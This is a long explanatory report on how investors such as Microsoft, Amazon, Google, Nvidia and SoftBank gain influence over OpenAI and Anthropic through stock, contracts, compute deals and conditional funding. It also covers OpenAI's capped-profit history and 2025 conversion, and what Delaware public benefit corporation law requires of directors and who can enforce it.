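# Investor access and influence over frontier AI under capped-profit and public benefit structures

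## How investors can gain a hold on a frontier AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. Two of the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both have raised large sums from a few technology companies and funds, under legal structures that keep those investors from taking control outright. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's for-profit company. Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock in Anthropic.

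Both developers are working on increasingly general systems, which may reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most valuable work. An investor with a hold on the developer might then have some hold on AGI. How much depends on terms that get little press coverage, because an investor without a vote can still have leverage through a licence, a supply contract or promised funding that the developer badly needs.

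### Why developers need so much outside money

In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that training a then-current model cost close to $1 billion and that he expected the cost to be $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. His remark appears in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator. The main expense is computing power, or "compute", which requires specialised chips and data centres to house them. Developers need compute both to train models and to answer users' requests.

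Since then the sums have grown past what ordinary venture capital can supply. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion, and the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank $30 billion each, for a total of $110 billion. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted about $141 billion raised and roughly $800 billion of compute commitments. The money raised was less than a fifth of those commitments, which leaves customers, lenders and further investors to cover the rest.

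Few organisations can invest this much money, and several of them also sell what the developer will spend it on. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power from their data centres, which is known as cloud computing, and Nvidia designs the chips. FTC staff use the term "circular spending" for deals in which a cloud company invests in a developer and the developer commits to spend much of the investment on that company's cloud.

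OpenAI and Anthropic also share backers. Microsoft and Nvidia, long associated with OpenAI, committed money to Anthropic in late 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). Amazon, an Anthropic backer, also invested in OpenAI. By the time Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, Google had invested about $33 billion in it, according to Lichtenberg (2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). OpenAI was still private that month and was reportedly raising another $11 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

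| Investor | Other business | Money in OpenAI | Money in Anthropic | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Cloud provider; sells its own AI products | A reported $13.75 billion by October 2024; took part in the March 2026 round | $5 billion committed in late 2025; bought more at the listing | FTC, Deutscher, Nolan, Lichtenberg |
| Amazon | Cloud provider; sells its own Nova models | $50 billion announced in February 2026 | About $18 billion by November 2026 | OpenAI, Lichtenberg |
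| Google | Cloud provider; sells its own Gemini models | – | About $33 billion, including $10 billion at the listing | Lichtenberg |
| Nvidia | Designs AI chips | $30 billion announced in February 2026 | $10 billion committed in late 2025; bought more at the listing | OpenAI, Nolan, Lichtenberg |
| SoftBank | Investment group | $30 billion announced in February 2026 | – | OpenAI |

### Shares, votes and contracts

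OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware corporate law governs them. A share of stock usually carries a vote and a claim on the company's profits, through dividends or a rise in the share's value. The vote gives limited direct power. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company or oversees those who do. Stockholders with votes elect the directors, can usually remove them by a majority vote, and must approve some major transactions. The board makes most other decisions, including whether to hire or fire the chief executive.

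Directors owe duties to the corporation and its stockholders, and are not the agents of whoever elected them. The state's own guide, Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, describes two duties. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company's best interests and not put their own interests first. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Under a presumption called the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a board's decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors have no conflict of interest and the board acts carefully and in good faith. In practice, this gives a board a lot of room to refuse what a large investor wants, provided the investor cannot replace the board.

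A company can separate the right to profits from the right to vote. Its certificate of incorporation, or founding document, can create several classes of stock with different rights. It can give one class the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's listing papers provide for five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale to the public. The listing left Amazon and Google with about 28% of the company between them and no votes, while the seven co-founders keep control through a single special share.

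Investors can also gain rights by contract. Section 122(18) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* allows a company to promise a current or future stockholder that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with that stockholder's approval. An investor with few or no votes can therefore hold a veto, as long as the promise does not conflict with the certificate of incorporation. A company can also sign a licence or supply agreement with anyone, including those who hold no stock.

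From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI raised money through a capped-profit company. Its investors could receive returns only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and the rest went to a nonprofit. Under a cap of ten times, someone who invested $1 million could take out at most $10 million. Microsoft's share of the profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion. A profit cap limits investors' returns but does not change their votes or contracts.

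Both developers are now public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those the company affects and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...". The certificate of incorporation, rather than PBC status, determines who chooses the directors.

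### Six channels of influence

The FTC report is the best official guide to how these deals work, because the agency could order Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over internal documents. But the documents stop at September 2024, and staff redacted so much before publication that readers often learn only that "at least one" partnership had a certain term, not which one. Anthropic's listing has since made many of its contracts public. OpenAI does not plan to list until 2027, so outsiders still rely more on its announcements and on press reports.

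The most familiar channel is a claim on profits, which can take the form of stock or a share of the developer's revenue. Press accounts that the FTC cites describe revenue sharing in all three partnerships it studied. A claim on profits gives an investor no control by itself, but it does give the investor a motive to use any other influence it has. That motive can be strong. Alphabet has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its private stake, according to Lichtenberg.

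Votes and board seats come closest to what people usually mean by control. An investor that can elect a majority of directors can, in time, change the company's leadership and plans. One that can elect a single director gets a say in board decisions and access to board papers. A board observer receives the papers and attends meetings but can't vote. Microsoft held an observer seat at OpenAI until July 2024, and when it left, a company spokesperson said that Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI. Earlier, one person had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

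A model licence gives an investor the right to use the developer's models and related intellectual property without owning them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any models that reached AGI, Fortune reported at the time. A licence gives the investor a much stronger hold if it includes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, than if it only allows requests to the developer's servers, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, claimed the stronger hold in November 2023, when he said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". OpenAI's board had just dismissed its own chief executive and Nadella had customers to reassure, so his remark is weaker evidence than the contract would be. But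 the FTC also found that several partnerships gave the cloud company access to core technology, and that one cloud company saw its deal as a "bridge" until its own models could compete.

An investor can also gain a hold on a developer by supplying its computing power. A developer cannot easily move a large training project to another company's data centres, and for years OpenAI was not allowed to, because it had agreed to use Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider. That exclusivity ended with the 2025 restructuring. Long commitments can bind a developer even without exclusivity. Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud providers may put their own computing needs, or those of other customers, ahead of Anthropic's.

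Investors can also attach conditions to their money. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic but paid only $10 billion immediately, with the other $30 billion depending on milestones, Nolan reports. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the contracts Anthropic later disclosed allow Google to tie that $30 billion to revenue targets. Such terms could affect decisions about models even though they give Google no say over any particular one, because a developer that withholds a product for safety reasons also loses revenue that would help it qualify for the next payment.

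The last channel is pressure without formal rights. A developer knows that it may need to ask an existing investor for more money. It may also rely on that investor to sell its products. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that these partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Lina Khan, who opened the FTC inquiry when she chaired the agency, has said that the investors' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators. Such conflicts are a reason to expect pressure, but they don't prove that anyone has applied it. The FTC found at least one partnership in which the cloud company's executives could consult with or advise the developer, and it noted that companies varied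 in how they used such rights. This is the hardest of the six channels to document because informal pressure, such as a phone call, doesn't appear in a contract.

### Who could build, release, copy or stop an AGI system?

"Who controls OpenAI?" is too blunt a question for arrangements like these, because the answer can differ from one decision to the next. Four decisions about an AGI system matter most:

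- Build: who can have the system trained, and who can deny it the money or the chips?
- Release: who chooses when other people get to use it, which people, and on what terms?
- Copy: who can obtain the weights, or the methods for producing them, and so run or rebuild the system without the developer?
- Stop: who can halt the training, or switch off a system already in use, and make the halt last?

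The power to order something differs from the power to prevent it. A board of directors can order a training run. A cloud company usually cannot, but it may be able to prevent one by failing to deliver the computing power. A licensee that already has the model weights may be able to use them against the developer's wishes.

A contract can give an investor influence over model releases without voting rights. In at least one of the partnerships that the FTC examined, the developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it sold directly, so it effectively could not launch a new model on its own service first. The cloud company could not make the developer release a model, but once the developer chose to release one, the contract required it to offer that model on the partner's cloud.

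The decision to stop depends on the other three, especially copying. Suppose a developer's board concludes that a system is dangerous and orders staff to shut it down. If the only copies of the weights are on machines the developer controls, that order is enough. If an investor has its own copy, the board also needs either a contractual right to make the investor stop or the investor's agreement, and it may need one or the other within days.

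## What a profit cap limits and why OpenAI dropped it

OpenAI's leaders treated the profit cap as a safeguard, although a cap doesn't directly settle any of those four decisions. In 2019 they expected to need billions of dollars for computing power, more than they could raise in donations, and they did not want the value of AGI to go to whoever supplied the money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2020 that a company that built AGI might capture a vast share of all future wealth, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". *An Open Letter*, Not For Private Gain's protest against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the remark.

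### How the 2019 partnership paid its investors

OpenAI set up a limited partnership called OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business while limited partners put in money and share the profits. OpenAI's nonprofit owned the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. OpenAI (2019) laid out the terms in its announcement, *OpenAI LP*:

1. Each investor agreed a cap with OpenAI in advance, as a multiple of the money put in.
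2. The nonprofit's board decided whether to pay anything out. Directors with a financial stake in the partnership could not vote on payouts, and only a minority of directors could hold such a stake.
3. Investors and employees received their share of any payouts until they reached their caps.
4. The nonprofit received everything above the caps.

For investors in the first round, who included Khosla Ventures and the entrepreneur Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, the cap was 100 times their investment. An investor who put in $1 billion, for example, would have had a cap of $100 billion. If that investor's share of OpenAI's profits came to $40 billion, the investor would keep all of it. If the share came to $250 billion, the investor would keep $100 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $150 billion.

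A limit that high drew doubts from the start, TechCrunch reported. Very few investments have ever returned a hundredfold.

OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds, and it seems to have done so. In 2021 Altman said that the cap was "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post correcting the common belief that the 100-times cap applied to every investor. OpenAI negotiated each cap with the investor rather than using a formula tied to its valuation. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, did not get the 100-times terms because it was not part of the first round.

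OpenAI also warned investors in writing that they might get nothing. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) quotes an operating agreement that advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. The general partner could spend all the cash on research, with no obligation to the limited partners. Similar wording is on the front page of the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023) of Aestas, LLC, a holding company for interests in OpenAI. There, the duty to the mission takes precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit".

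Unlike the cap, these clauses gave the nonprofit's board legal protection if it disappointed investors. The board could withhold payouts for years on the grounds that safety research or a slower release served the mission better. But Aprill and colleagues stress that such clauses are worth little unless directors are willing to use them.

### Microsoft's claim of $92 billion

OpenAI and Microsoft never published the terms of Microsoft's investment in full. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaked documents and from exhibits in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, that went to trial in 2026. The leaks came first, in January 2023, when Microsoft was adding $10 billion to the $3 billion it had already invested or promised. Kahn (2023), in *Who's getting the better deal in Microsoft's $10 billion tie-up*, drew on documents that Fortune had seen and reported this order of payment:

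- Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion.
- It would then take 49% until it reached a cap of $92 billion.
- After that its stake would revert to the nonprofit.

During the 49% stage, other investors would take another 49% and the nonprofit 2%, according to *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say* (Mathews and Kahn, 2023).

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) traced the $92 billion figure to Microsoft planning documents from early 2023, including a memo to the board from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Nadella confirmed the memo's figures at trial. The sources differ on what the $92 billion includes. Kahn added it to the $13 billion of recovered capital, for a total of $105 billion, while in the testimony it was the overall return. Microsoft's cap was therefore seven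 or eight times its investment, which fits Altman's "single digits".

Microsoft was far from reaching its profit cap. On the reported percentages, OpenAI would have had to make about $180 billion in profits before Microsoft's claim ran out, or about $205 billion on Kahn's reading. Kahn estimated that this would take a decade even if OpenAI became profitable in 2024 and doubled its profit every year. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI instead expected to lose $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion.

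The cap was also due to rise. Press reports in 2023 described an increase of 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI did not acknowledge at the time. The 2023 memo contained the same figure. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that Microsoft's target was to grow at that rate, on top of adjustments for inflation, until OpenAI had paid it. Four increases of 20% would take $92 billion to about $191 billion.

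If the 20% annual increase applied to the whole amount outstanding, the first increase alone would add $18.4 billion. With Microsoft taking 75% of profits, OpenAI would have needed about $25 billion of profit that year just to stop the amount owed to Microsoft from growing. For a company still making losses, a cap on those terms works more like a loan at 20% interest that the borrower doesn't have to repay than like a limit on returns.

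One argument for increasing the cap over time is that a fixed cap gives investors a reason to press for quick profits, since $92 billion in 2030 is worth far more to them than $92 billion in 2050. A growing cap reduces what they lose by waiting. But each increase comes out of what the nonprofit would otherwise receive at the end.

### Money that depended on ending the structure

By 2024 the structure was making it harder to raise money, according to OpenAI. In December of that year, the company confirmed that it planned to change the structure, Fortune (2024) reported. Altman had already been telling European officials that OpenAI could not raise money without a new one, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's new fundraising could bring on more regulatory heat for Microsoft*.

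Part of the difficulty was that investors each had a right to different slices of OpenAI's future profits, as Levine (2025) described in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*. A new investor had to work out who would be paid before them, and how much. The size of the caps was also a problem. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay every holder in full. Apart from yearly increases in the caps, that was also the most those holders could collectively receive. Once people thought OpenAI might be worth $300 billion or $500 billion, capped claims could not reflect the higher price.

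OpenAI could have kept the partnership and negotiated higher caps for new investors, but investors began to make their money conditional on a new structure. In the October 2024 round, which valued OpenAI at $157 billion, they reportedly put in $6.6 billion on the understanding that they could ask for it back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. The investors included Nvidia, SoftBank and the venture capital firm Thrive Capital.

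SoftBank's next commitment, made in March 2025, had an earlier deadline. Its $30 billion investment was contingent on the conversion, according to The Daily Upside's *Microsoft and OpenAI Finally Finalize Their Terms of Divorce*. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reported that in October SoftBank approved a $22.5 billion payment, again on condition that OpenAI complete the restructuring. Other accounts put smaller sums at risk. PYMNTS put the conditional equity financing at roughly $19 billion, and TBPN Digest (2025) reported that OpenAI would forfeit that amount if it had not converted by the end of 2025. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* counted $26.6 billion that investors might have been able to reclaim. The figures probably cover different parts of the same two rounds, though this can't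 be confirmed without the contracts. Each figure is several times OpenAI's 2024 revenue.

So investors who could not elect a director still had a large say in OpenAI's legal form. OpenAI's management also wanted the change, so the investors did not force it on the company. A condition of this kind can protect the investor and give managers a deadline to show to anyone who objects.

Uncapped profits mattered more to OpenAI's investors than ending the nonprofit's control. OpenAI's original plan, which became public in September 2024, would have removed both the profit caps and the nonprofit's control. In May 2025 OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control but still remove the caps. Obsolete predicted that investors would agree to this and not ask for their money back, because they were getting uncapped shares in return, and SoftBank did go ahead.

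OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent. After months of stalemate, the two companies signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2025 and agreed on final terms the following month.

### What each side gained in October 2025

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped claims with ordinary shares in a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. Shareholders now gain or lose in proportion to their holdings, with no cap on gains.

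| Holder | Claim before | Claim after | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 75% and then 49% of profits, up to $92 billion plus yearly increases | About 27%, worth $135 billion | Kahn, Luciano-Adams, OpenAI |
| The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation | About $6 billion, plus everything above all the caps | 26%, worth $130 billion, plus a warrant | Luciano-Adams, Transformer |
| Employees and other investors | Separately negotiated caps | About 47% | OpenAI, Transformer |

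Microsoft's 27% stake is worth more than its original cap of $92 billion if OpenAI is worth more than about $341 billion. After two yearly increases, the cap would have been about $132 billion and the break-even value about $491 billion. The conversion valued OpenAI at roughly $500 billion, above both break-even values.

This comparison understates the gain in one way, because the $92 billion was a total that OpenAI might have paid over many years if it made the profits, while the $135 billion was the estimated value of the shares on the day. By June 2026 OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. New share issues will have reduced Microsoft's percentage since the conversion, as earlier rounds had already reduced it from the 32.5% that OpenAI reported, but its stake would still be worth far more than the original cap.

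In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power, though OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also lost a defence against competition regulators. Before the conversion, Semafor reported, it had argued that it owned no part of OpenAI and only had a right to capped profits.

By dropping the profit cap, OpenAI got SoftBank's money and became a simpler company that it can list on a stock market. Its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft are still limited. GeekWire reports a cap of $38 billion under terms the companies revised in 2026.

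It is much harder to say whether the nonprofit got a fair deal. Under the old terms, it would have received large sums only after OpenAI had paid everyone else. It exchanged that claim for a share of every dollar from the beginning. Schizer testified that the 2023 agreement allocated the nonprofit $6.08 billion of the $275 billion, or about 2%, while Microsoft's allocation was about 15 times larger.

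Suppose for simplicity that the caps stayed at their 2023 level. If OpenAI eventually paid out $200 billion in total, the nonprofit would get about $4 billion under the old terms and $52 billion with a 26% stake. It would get the same amount under both arrangements if the total were about $363 billion. At $1 trillion, it would get $731 billion under the old terms and $260 billion under the new ones. The nonprofit therefore gave up money in the scenario that OpenAI was founded to prepare for, in which AGI makes the company enormously valuable.

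Critics have based their case on that scenario. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that OpenAI is a bet on extreme success, and that most of the bet's value lay in what the nonprofit would have received above the old caps, which came to only about $272 billion. He quotes an estimate by the journalist Garrison Lovely, who used an economist's model of AGI to imagine OpenAI being worth $30.9 trillion. Microsoft's $92 billion would be 0.3% of that, while a 27% stake would be $8.3 trillion. Mowshowitz thinks a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company.

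The yearly increases weaken this argument considerably. If all the claims grew at 20% a year and OpenAI paid nothing along the way, the $275 billion would exceed $1 trillion after eight increases. A company that eventually paid out $1 trillion would then have almost nothing left for the nonprofit beyond its 2%. The old terms favoured the nonprofit if OpenAI became extremely profitable soon, but favoured investors if success came slowly or OpenAI kept adding new investors with their own caps. People who expect AGI within a few years therefore have more reason to think the nonprofit sold too cheaply.

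The Foundation kept some protection against this outcome. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a warrant, meaning a right to receive more shares later, that takes effect if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant would provide. Depending on that number, the Foundation could recover much of what it gave up or very little. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, has nonetheless presented the Foundation's stake as one of the largest charitable endowments in the world. Musk asked a court to undo the for-profit structure, but in May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late (Fortune, 2026), so the trial did not settle whether the terms were fair.

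### Does a cap make investors less interested in control?

One argument for capping profits is that an investor whose return is capped at a fixed sum has no financial reason to push for more once that sum is secure. If OpenAI had built AGI and quickly paid Microsoft its $92 billion, Microsoft's profit share would have given it no motive to demand a hasty release or a higher price.

But this only works near the cap. An investor far below it gains from each extra dollar of profit, as a shareholder would, and Microsoft was always far below it. In documents from the Musk case, GeekWire found an email that Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in July 2019, a week before the company announced its first investment. She observed that the cap was larger than most public companies and wrote, "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to earn far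 more from selling cloud services than from any capped return.

Hood's second and more damaging point is that the cap applied to what OpenAI paid Microsoft as an investor, but not to what Microsoft earned by putting OpenAI's models into its own products or renting out computers to run them. The 2019 investment came with exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence. In 2023, while the cap was still in force, Microsoft obtained wider access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI, and the right to place 20 of its engineers inside the company. Nadella accepted at trial that this made about one in ten of OpenAI's engineers a Microsoft employee.

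Microsoft also seemed to care how OpenAI was run. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire also describes, gave limited partners approval rights over "Major Decisions", including mergers, payouts to partners and changes to the company's structure. Approval required a majority of partners, weighted by how much money they had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. A Microsoft executive testified that the company had "zero voting rights" on the board but that its approval rights covered the 2025 conversion. Microsoft could therefore demand something in return for letting OpenAI remove the cap on Microsoft's own profits.

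The partnership's other safeguard, which let the nonprofit's board lawfully refuse to pay investors anything, may even have increased their incentive to seek influence. An investor with billions at stake had a strong interest in who sat on that board.

A profit cap doesn't seem to determine how much control an investor ends up with, in either direction. A cap might lead investors to seek more control, since it limits their returns but not their access. The 2025 conversion fits that idea, because Microsoft gave up its cloud exclusivity when it gained uncapped shares. But OpenAI also needed more computing power than one supplier could easily provide, which is enough to explain that change. Uncapped returns don't necessarily come with control either, since Amazon and Google have no cap on what they can earn from their Anthropic stock and accepted shares without votes.

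The cap would have mattered most if OpenAI had reached AGI before its rivals. Kahn describes OpenAI in that case quickly paying off its debt to Microsoft, leaving Microsoft with a good profit but no ownership of one of the most powerful technologies in history. Any hold Microsoft kept on AGI would then have come from its licence.

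## What a public benefit corporation owes and who can enforce it

When OpenAI gave up its profit cap in October 2025, it became a public benefit corporation (PBC), as Anthropic already was. The same few sections of Delaware's General Corporation Law now govern what the directors of both companies owe and to whom. Delaware created the form in August 2013, according to *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, a guide for practising lawyers by Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo.

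On paper, OpenAI's mission lost priority when its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation (PBC). The old agreements with investors put the mission ahead of profit, whereas directors of a PBC weigh the two against each other. At OpenAI, however, conditions from two attorneys general put the mission first on safety matters.

### The duty to balance

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Section 365 requires the board to balance that benefit with the interests of stockholders and of the people the company materially affects, but does not specify how much weight each should get. A board could give stockholders' interests far more or far less weight than the other two and still claim to have balanced all three.

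The company also defines its own public benefit, which can be any positive effect, or any reduction in harm, for some group other than the stockholders as such. Anthropic's 2021 certificate referred to "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026), and later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Neither wording would help a director decide when to release a particular model.

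Directors who make such decisions have strong protection. A balancing decision satisfies their duties to the company and its stockholders if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The court doesn't consider whether the board struck the right balance.

"Disinterested" can also describe directors who own the company's stock, because owning it does not by itself create a conflict of interest. A chief executive with billions of dollars in shares can vote on a release that would raise their price and still count as disinterested. Without this rule, almost every start-up board would have a conflict, since start-ups pay founders and staff largely in shares. The test can therefore exclude a director with a stake in a supplier, but not one whose only personal interest is the company's share price.

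Directors who fail to meet the balancing requirement will rarely have to pay for it themselves. If they had no conflict of interest, the failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under two other provisions that let a company excuse its directors from damages and cover their legal costs. Before 2020 a company had to write this protection into its certificate, but it now applies unless the certificate removes it.

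### Who can sue

Anthropic's stated benefit is to humanity, but a member of the public who thinks the board has neglected humanity can't sue the directors, because Section 365 rules out any duty to people based on their interest in the public benefit. The PBC provisions don't give a regulator any role either.

Section 367 leaves enforcement to stockholders, and only to those with a large enough holding on the day they sue:

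- **Unlisted company:** the plaintiffs need at least 2% of the outstanding shares between them.
- **Company listed on a national exchange:** they need 2% of the shares or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less.

Open Casebook points out that an ordinary corporation has no such minimum for a derivative suit, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf. Delaware thus made the duty to balance harder to enforce than a director's ordinary duties.

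OpenAI is still unlisted. At the $852 billion valuation set by its March 2026 funding round, a 2% stake would be worth about $17 billion. Microsoft, SoftBank and the OpenAI Foundation each own well over 2%. Employees might reach the threshold together if enough of them were willing to sue their employer. Apart from the Foundation, the stockholders with the power to make OpenAI's board take the public benefit seriously are therefore mostly investors who would profit if it didn't. These investors could also sue on the grounds that the board gave too little weight to stockholders' financial interests, which are part of the balance it must strike.

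An investor doesn't need voting shares to bring this suit, because section 367 counts all outstanding shares. Amazon and Google could therefore sue Anthropic's directors even though their stock is non-voting. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, probably could not, because it holds only one share, which has no economic rights and which it cannot sell.

Anthropic's stock market listing made it much easier to sue to enforce its public benefit. Plaintiffs would need $20 billion of shares in an unlisted company worth $1 trillion, but only $2 million of shares if the same company were listed. A charity, a pension fund or a long-serving engineer could own that much, so Anthropic's largest investors are no longer the only ones who can bring such a suit.

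Campaigners would still face other obstacles. A plaintiff in a derivative suit must generally have owned shares when the board made the decision being challenged, so campaigners could not buy shares afterwards in order to sue. They would have to show that the decision failed the lenient test in section 365. If they won, they could probably get a court order but no damages from the directors. They would also be paying for a lawsuit that might reduce the value of their shares.

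### What the company has to report

Stockholders need to know about a decision before they can challenge it, and Section 366 requires a PBC to send them a statement at least every two years. The statement must cover the board's objectives for the public benefit, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives. The board chooses the objectives and the standards. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, though it can bind itself to do both.

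Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) goes beyond the legal minimum. Anthropic made it public and promises a new one every year. Most of it assesses progress towards five goals, or "pillars", and it ends with a commentary from the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The goals are extremely broad. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* page lists them:

1. The technical problems of AI safety are solved.
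2. AI safety is a universal practice, with laws to back it.
3. AI strengthens democracy and global stability.
4. AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.
5. Everyone shares in AI's benefits.

No company could achieve most of these outcomes alone. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, acknowledges in the foreword that the company controls some directly and depends on governments and other organisations for the rest.

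Some of her evidence is specific. Security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The World Health Organization's Africa office can now write its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a day. In Burkina Faso, dashboards that Claude built from clinic registers showed that over 6,000 women had prenatal check-ups but only 1,762 gave birth with a health worker in attendance.

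These benefits are real, but they come from people using Anthropic's product, and the same examples would help to sell it. A stockholder can learn little from them about what the board does when public benefit and profit diverge. A stockholder would learn more from an account of a decision that cost the company money, such as holding back a model, with the revenue lost and the directors' reasons. Section 366 doesn't require a company to disclose any of this.

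Such evidence is scarce, perhaps because, as Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains, most of what the company does for its mission also has commercial value, including safety research, biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, as saying that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

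In October 2026, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion, the initial 5% would be worth $50 billion, a large sum for the other stockholders to give up. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so it keeps control of the money. Giving away shares also doesn't require the board to build or release anything differently.

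Investors may learn more from the stock market listing than from the benefit report. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, told Ortutay that a listed company must answer many questions, partly because securities law requires it and partly because it wants investors' trust.

### A delay, an early release and a high bid

Suppose Anthropic's board sees worrying test results for a new model and holds it back for six months. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a filing cited in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026). At that rate, about $3.7 billion a month, losing a fifth of its sales over the six months would cost the company more than $4 billion.

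If a PBC's directors had studied the results, considered the cost of delaying the release and had no conflict of interest, a suit against them would almost certainly fail. But an ordinary company's board could usually defend the same delay by arguing that a disaster would ruin the company. PBC status matters when the directors can't honestly argue that, because they expect the release to benefit stockholders even in the long run while harming other people. This is plausible with AGI, because the worst harms might fall almost entirely on people who own no shares.

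The law protects these directors from lawsuits, but not from other pressure. Stockholders can still vote out the directors they elect, and a delay could jeopardize any funding that depends on revenue targets.

Now suppose the board sees the same results and releases the model at once because a rival is about to launch. The board would probably win this case too. It could argue that the company serves its mission by staying ahead. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside lawyers, describes the founders' long-held view that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. On that reasoning, almost any release could count as promoting the public benefit. Kreps wonders whether competition from Chinese open models will lead American developers to rethink their guardrails. If it did, the duty to balance would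 do little to stop them.

A plaintiff's best argument would be that the directors were not informed. If they had never seen the test results, they would lose the protection of section 365. A board therefore has good reason to ask for safety evidence before a launch, but it can go ahead once it has considered that evidence. People injured by the model might have a negligence or product liability claim, as they would against any company.

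PBC status matters most when someone wants to buy the company. Once an ordinary Delaware company puts itself up for sale for cash, its directors have to seek the best price they can reasonably get. If Twitter had been a PBC when Elon Musk bought it in 2022, its directors could have refused his offer. It was an ordinary company, and Gadinis says the offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum.

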